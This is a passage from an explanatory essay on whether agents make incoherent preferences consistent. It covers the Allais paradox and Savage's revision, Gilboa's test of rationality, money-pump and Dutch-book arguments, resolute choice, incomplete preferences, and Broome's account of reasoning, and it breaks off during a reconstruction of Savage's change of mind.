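# Do agents make their preferences consistent once they notice a conflict?

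## What are incoherent preferences, and what counts as revising them?

Decision theory studies how people choose between options, especially risky ones, and how they ought to choose. Its theories rest on axioms, which are principles that preferences should satisfy. A person's preferences are incoherent when they don't jointly satisfy a given set of axioms. The American statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) became the standard statement of the theory, once found that his own preferences were incoherent. In May 1952, when he was in Paris to present his axioms at a conference on risk, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him over lunch to make two hypothetical choices between gambles. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes how his two answers together violated one of his axioms. Savage later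 reversed one of the answers and wrote in his book that he had "corrected an error".

At the conference, Savage had called his axioms principles that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene" (quoted from the proceedings in Mongin 2019, *The Allais paradox*). This implies that people who are shown they have broken an axiom will want to correct the violation. Allais thought that a perfectly sensible person might look at the conflict and keep both answers. According to Mongin, hardly anyone at the conference believed that ordinary people obeyed the axioms in practice, so they disagreed about what a rational person does on reflection.

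### The Allais gambles

Savage stated the prizes in dollars. Each row below gives the probability of each prize, and "nothing" means the person's wealth doesn't change.

| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The person chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and then separately between Gambles 3 and 4. Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, calculates that the smaller prize was worth about $285,000 at Savage's exchange rate of 350 francs to the dollar. The sums in Savage's book are larger and rounder, but they keep the ratio of five to one.

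Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and he guessed that many of his readers would too. He explained that in the first pair, the chance of a very large fortune does not make up for even a small risk of losing a large one that is otherwise certain. In the second pair, he thought the chances of winning are nearly the same, so one may as well choose the gamble with the larger prize.

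Savage's theory is a version of expected utility theory. It assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Write u for utility. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must then have

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Taking 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves

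0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must have

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000) + 0.89 u($0),

and taking 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000).

The two results contradict each other. The calculation doesn't depend on how much the person values money or how cautious she is, so no amount of caution built into the utilities can make the two answers consistent. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, describe this general use of decision theory as a coherence test, in which one asks whether any model of the right kind could justify a given set of decisions. No expected utility model could justify Savage's two answers.

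Savage changed his mind because of a table, not the algebra. He imagined settling all four gambles with a lottery of 100 equally likely tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of the tickets from 12 to 100 is drawn, Savage's choice of gamble makes no difference in either pair. So only tickets 1 to 11 can matter, and on those tickets the two pairs are identical. In both, he is choosing between a certain $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the certain $500,000, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, although he admitted that his first preferences still attracted him.

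Savage's argument depends on how the table arranges the tickets. Mongin reports that Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that other layouts give the same probabilities. If Gamble 4's ten winning tickets are moved from 2–11 to 91–100, its chances stay the same, but deleting the tickets on which the options agree no longer turns the two pairs into the same choice. Mongin concludes that Savage's argument is specious. That seems too strong, because most people would say that two gambles with the same prizes and the same probabilities are equally good. Anyone who agrees can swap the new layout for Savage's, and the conflict returns. But the swap requires that extra premise, along with transitivity, and a person could reject the premise, for instance because she minds what the gamble she turned down would have paid on the ticket that came up. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty*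 (1987) makes a similar point and proposes to refocus the whole dispute on transitivity and on the principle that only the probabilities of outcomes count. Savage had shown that his answers conflicted with a set of principles taken together, and he chose to trust the principles.

### Preferences, choices and axioms

Dietrich and colleagues use "preference" to mean a mental state, the attitude of ranking one option above another. Savage officially defined it in terms closer to behaviour. Roughly, a person prefers one option to another if she would take it when those were the only two available. A choice is the act of taking an option. A belief is the attitude of holding that something is true, and it can come in degrees, expressed as probabilities. In the ticket example, Savage believed that all the tickets were equally likely and preferred the gift to the ten-to-one chance, so he would choose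 Gamble 3.

A person's choices can differ from her preferences, though both Savage and Allais took it for granted that the two match. She may tick the wrong box, or switch her answer to please whoever is asking, and she has not revised a preference in either case.

The axioms that matter most in what follows are these.

| Axiom | Requirement | Someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. | She prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. |
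| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. | He cannot rank a career in law against one in music, and a slightly higher salary in either does not settle it. |
| Independence (sure-thing principle) | An outcome that two gambles share should not affect which of them the agent prefers. | Savage at lunch, taking Gambles 1 and 4. |
| First-order stochastic dominance | The agent should prefer a gamble that is at least as likely to reach every prize level, and likelier to reach some. | She takes a 40% chance of $100 over a 50% chance of $100. |
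| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whoever chooses an option from a larger set also chooses it from any smaller set that contains it. | He orders fish from a menu of fish, steak and soup, but steak once the soup has run out. |

The salary in the completeness example helps distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference. If the man were indifferent between the two careers, a small bonus attached to one would make him prefer it. When it does not, his preferences are incomplete, meaning that he neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them.

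Independence comes in two versions. Savage's, which he labelled P2, concerns states of the world, such as which ticket comes up. His example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Democrat would. Savage thought the man should buy without waiting for the result. The other version concerns probabilities alone. If a person prefers one gamble to another, she should still prefer it after someone mixes each, in the same proportion, with a third. For example, Gamble 2 amounts to an 89% chance of $500,000 and an 11% chance of playing a smaller gamble, which pays $2,500,000 ten times out of eleven. Gamble 4 amounts to an 89% chance of nothing and an 11% chance of playing the same smaller gamble. Writers often treat the two versions as one, as Allais did, but Mongin stresses that they are not mathematically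 equivalent.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects these axioms with the calculation above. A person's preferences among gambles with known probabilities satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Continuity is a technical condition that means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. The assignment is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

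The theorem implies that anyone who gives the Allais answers violates at least one axiom, but it doesn't settle whether that is a problem. Allais thought rationality required only an ordering of the options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and first-order stochastic dominance. He deliberately left out independence, arguing that a very prudent person has good reason to give special weight to certainty. He also held that the chances within a gamble can complement one another, so the value of an 11% chance of a fortune can depend on whether the other 89% brings the same fortune or nothing. By Allais's requirements, the pattern that Savage called an error is coherent. A claim that preferences are incoherent is therefore incomplete unless it names the axioms.

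### Noticing a conflict and responding to it

There are several steps between having a conflict and repairing it. A person can have a conflict without being aware of it, as Savage did from the moment he gave his second answer. Even after she notices it or someone shows it to her, she may not understand which principle her preferences break, or how. If she does understand, she may still not accept that it is a fault.

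Savage's case shows how separate these stages can be. Dietrich and colleagues point out that the algebra showed only that he had violated at least one of his axioms, because Allais had stated the gambles in terms of probabilities and Savage's axioms concern states of the world. Savage needed the ticket table to see that he had violated P2. Even then, he had to decide whether to revise his preferences. He wrote that a person who has tentatively accepted a theory must reflect on each such case and either keep her first impression or accept what the theory implies. Allais knew what independence required and could say exactly how his preferred answers violated it, but he saw nothing wrong with them.

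Claims that people remove their inconsistencies often treat these stages as one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in 1979, in a passage that Dietrich and colleagues quote, that decision makers normally correct their preferences when they realise they are inconsistent, but that in many situations they never get the opportunity to find out. Someone who keeps violating an axiom may not have noticed the conflict, so the violation alone is not evidence about what people do once they notice.

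Once she does understand the conflict, she can respond in four ways.

She can change a preference, which is what Savage did. The axiom did not tell him which one to change, since switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would have satisfied it equally well. He gave another example, with no risk in it. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which brings the bill to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage says that the man has made an error, and he means the temptation to buy. But the man could just as well conclude that he had been stingy about radios. As Dietrich and colleagues observe, Savage never explains what makes one comparison correct and the other mistaken. (Whether a person can get from a conflict to a particular repair by reasoning alone is a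 question they analyse formally, and it has a literature of its own.)

She can reject the axiom, as Allais did. The preferences stay and the standard goes.

She can redescribe the options so that the conflict disappears. Winning nothing in Gamble 2 is a bitter result because she could have had $500,000 for certain, whereas in Gamble 4 she expected to win nothing. If these are different outcomes, they may have different utilities, and the contradiction no longer follows. For example, if winning nothing normally has a utility of 0, $500,000 a utility of 1, $2,500,000 a utility of 1.2, and winning nothing after refusing a certain $500,000 a utility of −2, then Gamble 1 scores 1 against 0.99 for Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 scores 0.12 against 0.11 for Gamble 3. Savage's lunchtime answers now maximise expected utility. However, with fine enough descriptions anyone can make any pattern of choice consistent,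 including the one with tea, coffee and juice. The response is convincing only when she really does care about the difference between the outcomes, and would care about it even where it didn't resolve a conflict in her preferences.

She can instead leave the conflict unresolved. She agrees that her preferences clash, and perhaps that they should not, but she cannot tell which to give up or does not think deciding is worth the effort.

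Only a change of preference is sure to show up in her later choices. If she instead rejected independence, redescribed the prizes or ignored the conflict, she would give the same two answers when offered the same gambles again. An observer would have to ask for her reasons to tell these three responses apart.

### Gilboa's test

In *Questions in Decision Theory*, the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa (2010) calls a way of behaving rational for a person if she does not want to change it when someone shows her an analysis of it. The analysis must not add new facts, so a gambler who regrets a bet because it lost may still have been rational to place it. But someone who wants to change her choices merely because a theorist has pointed out a cycle in her preferences was irrational by her own standards.

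The same answers to the Allais gambles can therefore be irrational for one person and rational for another, and experiments are needed to find out how many people fall into each group. Theorists usually regard transitivity as more basic than independence, but Gilboa thinks they should gather evidence on this, and he allows that the answer may vary with education, profession or culture. If people who hear the explanation want to change their choices, it makes sense to teach them the axioms. If they hear it and keep their choices, the theory has failed as advice as well as description, and in his view the theory has to change. Choice data alone cannot show which is the case, because someone has to ask the person whether she regrets her choice. For that reason, he adds, the test is hard to apply to organisations, animals or computer programs.

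The test treats three of the four responses alike. A person who rejects the axiom, one who redescribes the options and one who is content to leave the conflict alone all count as rational, because none of them wishes to change anything. That may be acceptable, since the test is supposed to leave the verdict to the person herself. Gilboa himself describes a more awkward result. Two people, A and B, both give the Allais answers, and a theorist then explains the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory to them. A understands the independence axiom and wishes to change her choice, while B does not follow the explanation. By the definition, A was irrational and B was rational. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that discusses new legal scholarship, calls the definition very odd because it makes recalcitrant people more rational than thoughtful ones.

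Gilboa can accept that consequence, since he does not mean "rational" as a compliment. But B is a problem for anyone who wants to know whether people repair their conflicts. She persists because she did not understand the explanation, so her persistence is not evidence about whether she would reject independence if she understood it. Interpreting the evidence requires a narrower distinction than Gilboa's. A mistake is an axiom violation that the agent would correct after understanding it, and an intentional violation is one that she keeps after understanding it. B's answers cannot yet be classified as either.

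To separate the two, an experimenter needs some way to check understanding. Mongin suggests having people choose between gambles, then rate how far they agree with general rules of conduct, and then choose between new gambles. Those whose final choices follow the rules they endorsed would count as rational, whether the rules were Savage's or Allais's. B could still pass by luck, but she would have to apply a rule to new gambles without having understood it.

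## Does being exploitable give an agent a reason to revise?

Savage lost nothing by giving Allais two inconsistent answers, because the gambles were hypothetical. But many theorists believe that incoherent preferences can cost an agent money, and that this shows what is wrong with such preferences. They usually demonstrate this with a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together are certain to leave her worse off.

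### A money pump and a Dutch book

Consider again the woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. Suppose she starts with tea and would pay $1 to exchange any drink for one she prefers.

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Tea | Juice | $1 |
| Second | Juice | Coffee | $2 |
| Third | Coffee | Tea | $3 |

Each of the three trades was an improvement by her own standards, but she ends up with her tea back and $3 less, and the seller can begin again.

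Preference cycles can come from ordinary motives. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a new professor in 1955 who cares about both rank and pay. When two contracts differ by $500 in salary, he prefers the higher rank, but when they differ by $1,000, he prefers the higher salary. A dean who knows this charges him $20 for each of three exchanges, which leave him with the contract he started with.

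A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs, much as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. It is a set of bets, each acceptable given the agent's probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it will stay dry. If he values a ticket at its prize multiplied by his probability of winning, he will pay $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and another $6 for one that pays $10 if it doesn't. He spends $12 and exactly one ticket pays out, so he loses $2 whatever the weather. In general, if exactly one of a set of possibilities must happen and his probabilities for them add up to s, he pays $10 × s for tickets that bring in $10, so he loses money when s is greater than one. When s is less than one, the bookmaker profits by buying the tickets from him instead.

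In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) states a standard result that a bookmaker can get an agent to accept a set of bets with a guaranteed loss if and only if the agent's degrees of belief violate the axioms of probability. Thornley points out that this result doesn't constrain preferences. The tea drinker's degrees of belief could satisfy all the axioms.

The man's preferences conflict whether or not a bookmaker exploits them, though the bookmaker makes the conflict easier to see. Together, the two tickets pay $10 for certain. He values them at a total of $12 when they come separately, but presumably at $10 when someone describes them as a sum of money.

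### An agent who sees the trades coming

The tea drinker went wrong by considering each trade as if it were the last. Suppose she knows about all three trades beforehand, and refusing any of them ends the offers. She can then use backward induction, working out what she would do at the last stage and reasoning back to the first.

At the third trade she would be holding coffee, and she would pay another dollar for tea. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave her with tea and $3 less, while refusing it would leave her with juice, which she prefers, and only $1 less. So she would refuse the second trade. Knowing this, she can accept the first trade and stop there, having paid $1 for a drink she prefers to the one she started with. Gustafsson agrees that this defeats the standard pump. He adds that losing to someone who knows more about what is coming isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality,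 so a convincing pump has to work on an agent who knows the whole arrangement.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) took up this problem. In the pump associated with it, the seller repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. This time only the swap from coffee back to tea costs money, say $1. She will accept whatever comes third, because nothing follows it. Suppose she accepts juice at the first offer. The seller then offers coffee. If she takes it, he will next offer tea for $1, and she will take that too. If she refuses, he will offer coffee again and she will end up with coffee. She prefers tea to coffee even at a cost of $1, so she would accept the coffee at the second offer.

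Now suppose she refuses juice at the first offer and the seller offers it again. If she accepts this time, the seller will offer coffee next, and she will take it. If she refuses again, she will take the juice at the third offer. She prefers coffee to juice, so she would accept the second offer and end up with coffee. So at the first offer, accepting leads to tea for $1 and refusing leads to coffee. She prefers the tea, even for $1, so she accepts, trades through juice and coffee, and pays a dollar for the tea she already had.

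This reasoning requires her to trust her own later judgement even after she has made an irrational choice. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider such trust implausible. Gustafsson shows that without it the pump can fail. If she expects to blunder after accepting the first offer, it can be rational for her to refuse it. The blunders she predicts would then come only after an irrational move, so nothing in her expectations is obviously unreasonable.

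The newer pump asks for the payment at the start.

1. The seller offers to go away and leave her with her tea for $1.
2. If she refuses, he offers her coffee in exchange for the tea, at no charge.
3. If she refuses that, he offers her juice in exchange for the tea, also at no charge, and then leaves.

At the third stage she would take the juice. So at the second stage she is choosing between coffee now and juice later, and she would take the coffee. At the first stage she is therefore choosing between tea for $1 and coffee, and she pays the dollar for the tea. At each stage, the choice she would make by backward induction ends the dealings, so she needs to trust her judgement only at points she could reach without acting irrationally. If small payments don't change her preferences, Gustafsson can add earlier rounds until she pays more than $1,000,000.

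The woman in this last case knows that she could keep her tea for free by refusing all three offers, but she also knows that she will accept the juice when it is offered. Noticing that she can be exploited doesn't protect her as long as she keeps the same preferences and chooses by them.

The argument still needs several assumptions. She must prefer tea to coffee by some margin, so that a small enough payment doesn't cancel the preference. Only the options still open to her at each stage may count. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for something she could have kept for free. Finally, preferences that would force her into such a payment in some possible situation must be irrational in every situation, even when nobody offers her anything. Rabinowicz himself questioned in 2000 whether exploitability necessarily proves irrationality.

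Another worry is that money pumps can also exploit coherent agents. In one example, a person is offered an endless series of trades. Each trade earns her money, but if she accepts them all, she must give everything back and pay a penalty. Each trade looks worth accepting, so it may seem that she should accept them all. Gustafsson replies that if she expected to accept every later trade, she would foresee that accepting the first one leads to the penalty, and she would refuse it.

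### Independence and keeping to a plan

The Allais preferences don't form a cycle, so exploiting someone who has them requires a different setup. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, uses a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. With Savage's four gambles, the tree starts with a fair coin toss. After heads she chooses between Gambles 1 and 2, and after tails between Gambles 3 and 4. Gambles 1 and 4 each carry a small fee, say $10, and the others are free. She shares Savage's lunchtime preference for Gambles 1 and 4, so she pays the fee whichever way the coin lands.

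Here are her chances before the toss, leaving out the fee, together with those of someone who makes the opposite choices.

| Plan | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 after heads, Gamble 4 after tails | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gamble 2 after heads, Gamble 3 after tails | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The chances are identical, so she has paid $10 for nothing. With the fee included, the first plan is the second with every prize $10 lower. Allais accepted first-order stochastic dominance, so he could not dispute the comparison between the rows. Gustafsson notes that Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends preferences like Allais's, also accepts the principle. They can, however, dispute the claim that the woman should make her choice after heads without regard to what she would have done after tails.

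That is the idea behind resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan even when one would now prefer to depart from it. A resolute woman compares whole plans before the toss. She adopts the free one and takes Gamble 2 after heads, although by then she would rather pay for Gamble 1. The tea drinker can likewise plan to refuse all the offers, refuse the juice when it comes, and keep both her tea and her dollar. Rabinowicz agreed that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he denied that rationality requires resoluteness, because he held that the requirements of rationality apply to actions one at a time.

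In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson goes further and argues that resoluteness cannot defend incoherent preferences at all. He considers three ways the tea drinker might manage to refuse the juice. First, she may still prefer the juice, all things considered, and so act against her own preference, which he regards as irrational. Second, adopting the plan may have changed her preference, so that she now wants the tea. She then escapes the pump, but only by giving up her cyclic preferences. Gustafsson remarks that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". Third, the plan may make her unable to accept the juice. In that case she had an additional option at the start, binding herself to refuse, which the original problem didn't include. If it had, the seller could have made that option too expensive to take.

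She might instead care about keeping to her plans, which would make "tea, as planned" a better outcome than "juice, after breaking the plan". This is the strategy of redescribing the options. Gustafsson replies that her reasons for making the plan no longer apply by the time the juice arrives, and that having made it does not in itself give her a reason to follow it. He says the same of a wish to avoid a money pump, since whatever she could have had earlier is now a sunk cost.

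His reply is most convincing where resoluteness works by changing what the agent wants, because the threat of exploitation has then led her to revise her preferences. It is less convincing against someone who rejects independence. A person who agrees with Allais that the chances within a gamble can complement one another can say that she preferred a whole plan and is carrying it out when she takes Gamble 2 after heads. Gustafsson thinks she is attending to possibilities that are no longer open. This is the original disagreement about independence, which the decision tree moves to a later time but does not settle.

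Even if Gustafsson is right that resoluteness is irrational, an agent could be resolute anyway. It would keep its money and its incoherent preferences.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is a special case, because the simplest pump against incomplete preferences allows a loss but doesn't force one. The man who cannot rank a career in law against one in music has a law job at $61,000. Someone offers to swap it for a music job, and then to swap the music job for the same law job at $60,000. He doesn't prefer the first law job to the music job, or the music job to the second law job, so he may accept both swaps and lose $1,000 a year for nothing. But he could refuse either swap without going against any of his preferences, whereas the tea drinker had to pay if she followed hers. The scheme is also a poor one for the exploiter, who will only have exchanged a music job for a law job if the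 man refuses the second swap.

Thornley proposes a policy that removes even the possibility of a loss. The agent never chooses an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. The man gave up the law job at $61,000, so he won't take the same job at $60,000 and stays in music. He loses nothing by staying, because he didn't prefer the lower-paid law job to music.

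Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that she knows what offers are coming, uses backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy would conflict with her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z and the policy ruled out Y for being worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, so she would have kept X.

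Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a more general result. In his rule, the agent chooses among the plans acceptable to her at the time, excluding any that another of those plans strictly beat at an earlier point. An agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcome. The proof relies on a weaker condition than transitivity, namely that her preferences contain no cycle in which at least one step is a strict preference and the rest are preferences or indifferences.

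Gustafsson objects, although in 2020 he wrote that arguments of this kind apparently could not show that rationality requires completeness. By 2022 he had designed a money pump that he thinks forces the loss. The man with the law job at $61,000 receives these offers in order. Accepting any of them ends the dealings, and refusing them all leaves him where he started.

| Offer | What he has if he accepts |
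|---|---|
| First | The law job at $60,000 |
| Second | The law job at $59,000 |
| Third | The music job |
| Fourth | The music job at $1,000 less |

Suppose none of these differences in pay is enough for him to rank law against music, and that he avoids risks that have no possible benefit. At the fourth offer he might accept or refuse, since he can't rank the worse music job against his law job. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving him with the worse music job, with no chance of anything he prefers to the better one, so he would take the better music job. At the second offer he can't rank law at $59,000 against that music job, so he might accept. Refusing the first offer then risks leaving him with law at $59,000, with no chance of anything he prefers to law at $60,000. He therefore accepts the first offer and gives up $1,000 a year to keep a job he already had.

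Thornley's policy blocks this pump. Once the man has turned down the better music job, he will not take the worse one, so he can refuse the third offer without risk. The danger at the second offer disappears in the same way. Gustafsson anticipates a defence of this type, the rule that one follows one's plan unless one prefers to depart from it, and denies that rationality could require it. By the fourth offer the better music job is no longer available, so having turned it down gives the man no reason to refuse the worse one.

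Gustafsson may be right about that, but the man only needs to follow the policy and be able to count on himself to do so, whether or not he is obliged to. Thornley distinguishes the claim that an agent is rationally required to satisfy an axiom from the claim that a capable agent will satisfy it, and Gustafsson's objection concerns the first. The policy also requires less of the man than resoluteness required of the tea drinker, because the man never has to refuse anything he prefers.

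Another objection is that the policy amounts to revising one's preferences without admitting it. After the man turns down the law job at $61,000, he will always choose music over law at $60,000, just as he would if he preferred music. A commenter on Petersen's article argues that an agent following his rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water.

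We can tell the difference by changing the man's history. If he had never had the law job at $61,000, he could still choose either music or law at $60,000, whereas someone who had filled the gap with a preference for music would choose music in both cases. This defence has limits, because when options appear that the agent did not know about, Petersen's rule can require it to choose a particular one of two options that it cannot rank. But he proves that if the agent can compare options within certain groups but not across them, the choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups. That may not satisfy the commenter, who is interested in how an agent behaves once it has started on a plan, and the objection still applies there.

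Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, meaning strategies that are worse for the agent than an available alternative. Wentworth had previously defended an agent that never trades one pizza topping for another when it can't rank the two. Such an agent can miss a sure gain. If the man has the law job at $60,000 and can get the law job at $61,000 only by first taking the music job, he will refuse the music job and miss the higher salary. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the parts of such an agent would agree on a contract that removed most of its incompleteness. But the loss comes from considering trades one at a time. A man who looks ahead takes both trades, and Petersen's theorem implies that a contract would bring no further sure gain to an agent who knows the options and follows Petersen's rule.

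Thornley's argument also assumes transitivity, which raises a less familiar difficulty. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it also accepts that one should not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. According to the article, the resulting money pump is more serious than the one against incompleteness. If the argument is right, an agent's preferences may not be able to be both incomplete and transitive. Petersen's weaker condition may help, since it lets an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z leave X and Z unranked, though not prefer Z to X.

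Gustafsson assumes completeness in his arguments for transitivity and for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs. Thornley concludes that if the case for completeness fails, money pumps have not established the other axioms either. That is true of the full axioms, but Gustafsson's pumps against strict cycles and against the Allais preferences don't assume completeness, so they still apply to agents with incomplete preferences. Such preferences are common in people, as Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, even though orthodox theory counts anyone who has them as irrational.

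### From exploitable to revising

Suppose the pump against the tea drinker succeeds completely. It shows that her preferences are irrational, but it takes another step to show that she will change them. Gustafsson is explicit that he is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. He wants an agent's rationality not to depend on her luck in meeting exploiters. Her incentive to change does depend on it. If nobody is running a pump, the cycle costs her nothing, and if somebody is, she may be able to stop dealing with him. (Experimenters have tried to exploit people in this way, and what happens then is an empirical question.)

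If she does want to revise, she can break the cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and the money pump doesn't determine which one she should reverse.

| Preference reversed | New ranking |
|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | Coffee, juice, tea |
| Coffee over juice | Juice, tea, coffee |
| Juice over tea | Tea, coffee, juice |

Each repair puts a different drink first, and all of them stop the losses equally well. She could also stop the losses by becoming indifferent between the three. Similarly, the man with the tickets could settle on a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of rain, and the bookmaker could not exploit him as long as he adjusted the chance of a dry day to match. Fear of exploitation can push an agent towards coherence, but it doesn't help her work out which of her preferences was mistaken.

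The threat also depends on the tea drinker counting the result as a loss. She has to care about what she ends up with, and she has to prefer having the tea and the $3 to having the tea alone. Someone who enjoys making the waiter change the order may think an hour of it is worth $3. Someone else may believe that one should always accept a polite offer, whatever drink one ends up with. Neither has reason to complain about the seller.

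### Katja Grace's question

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of artificial intelligence, has asked why that last preference should take priority over the others. Each of the three trades was an improvement by the tea drinker's own preferences, but together they were a loss. If she revises her preferences because of the loss, she is trusting that one comparison and ignoring the three that favored the trades.

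In Grace's main example, a person is indifferent between an apple and $1 and also between an apple and $2. He will trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and he will just as readily go from $1 to an apple to $2. By repeating these trades he can get from any sum of money to any other, so Grace says that he implicitly values them all the same. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to him, it is worth both one apple and two apples, so his valuation of bread is inconsistent too. Someone who values everything the same might see becoming more coherent as an improvement, but he could equally see becoming less coherent as one. Grace compares this to logic, where a single contradiction implies every statement.

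She doesn't think people are like this. They seem to her to become more coherent over time, and she wants an explanation that would also apply to minds very different from ours.

The man with the apples doesn't value everything alike. Grace's argument depends on his indifference being transitive, and it isn't. He doesn't mind any single exchange, but he takes the $2 if someone offers him a direct choice between $1 and $2. An incoherent agent may also be able to keep its incoherence from affecting its other preferences, as Grace suspected. For instance, many people refuse to put a price on things they hold sacred, and so long as they don't trade those things for money, confusion about one doesn't affect how they value the other.

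This still leaves the tea drinker with one comparison against three. A better reply is that the comparisons differ in kind. Suppose someone can have five lovely plates, the same five with ten ugly ones added, or five ordinary plates, and compares them two at a time. The larger set looks better than the lovely plates alone because it has more in it. The ordinary plates look better than the larger set because their average quality is higher. The lovely plates look better than the ordinary ones because they are of higher quality. Nobody seems to have run exactly this experiment, but it is easy to imagine the cycle arising because people notice different things in different pairs.

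If she pays 25 cents for each swap, she comes back to the five lovely plates with 75 cents less. Each swap involved a trade-off between things she cared about. Between the start and the end, though, only the money has changed, so nothing she cares about counts in favour of the loss. That gives her a reason to trust this comparison more than the ones behind each swap, and to make her preferences more consistent. It would be odd to make them less consistent, since that would give her more ways to lose money for nothing.

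But being exploitable mainly gives her a reason to stop trading. She can keep the lovely plates and never decide whether ten ugly ones would improve the set. To become coherent, she needs a more general wish that her preferences not work against each other. She might acquire one by experience. Each time she notices a conflict between two preferences and resolves it, she satisfies both better, so she is more likely to look for other conflicts. This could explain Grace's impression that people grow more coherent. It would work only where the conflict leaves her worse off and she can see that it does. Two preferences that never affect the same trade could stay in conflict for the rest of her life.

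## Can an agent reason its way to consistency, and must it?

Suppose the tea drinker does come to want her preferences to fit together. She accepts that preferences should not run in a cycle, and she can see that hers do. To end the cycle, she has to change at least one of them, but wanting a different preference doesn't produce it, just as wanting to believe that tomorrow will be sunny doesn't produce the belief.

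The philosopher John Broome addresses this gap in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) by distinguishing requirements of rationality from the process of reasoning. A requirement is a condition on the attitudes a person holds at one time, such as not having cyclic preferences. In reasoning, she calls some of her attitudes to mind and forms a new one by following a rule that seems right to her. If she is choosing a drink, for example, she reasons about the drinks and not about herself: "Rather tea than coffee. Rather coffee than juice. So, rather tea than juice." According to Dietrich and colleagues, Broome complains that many writers describe requirements and think they have finished, as if anyone who knew of a requirement could reason her way to meeting it.

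Broome sees several obstacles to an agent reasoning her way out of cyclic preferences. She can reason only by rules that seem right to her, and she can't make a rule seem right by deciding that it would be useful. She might try moving from "rationality requires me to have this preference" to an intention to have it, but Broome doubts that people can form preferences by intending to. A hypnotist might help her form it, but that would not be reasoning. Also, the requirement against cycles requires her to lack one of her preferences, and in Broome's account reasoning always ends in an attitude, never in the lack of one.

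### How Savage changed his mind

Savage seems to be a counterexample, because he noticed that he had violated his own axiom, reflected on it, and stopped violating it. Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct what happened in four stages.

1. Savage still has his lunchtime preferences for Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and for Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. They were immediate reactions to gambles that Allais had described by their probabilities.
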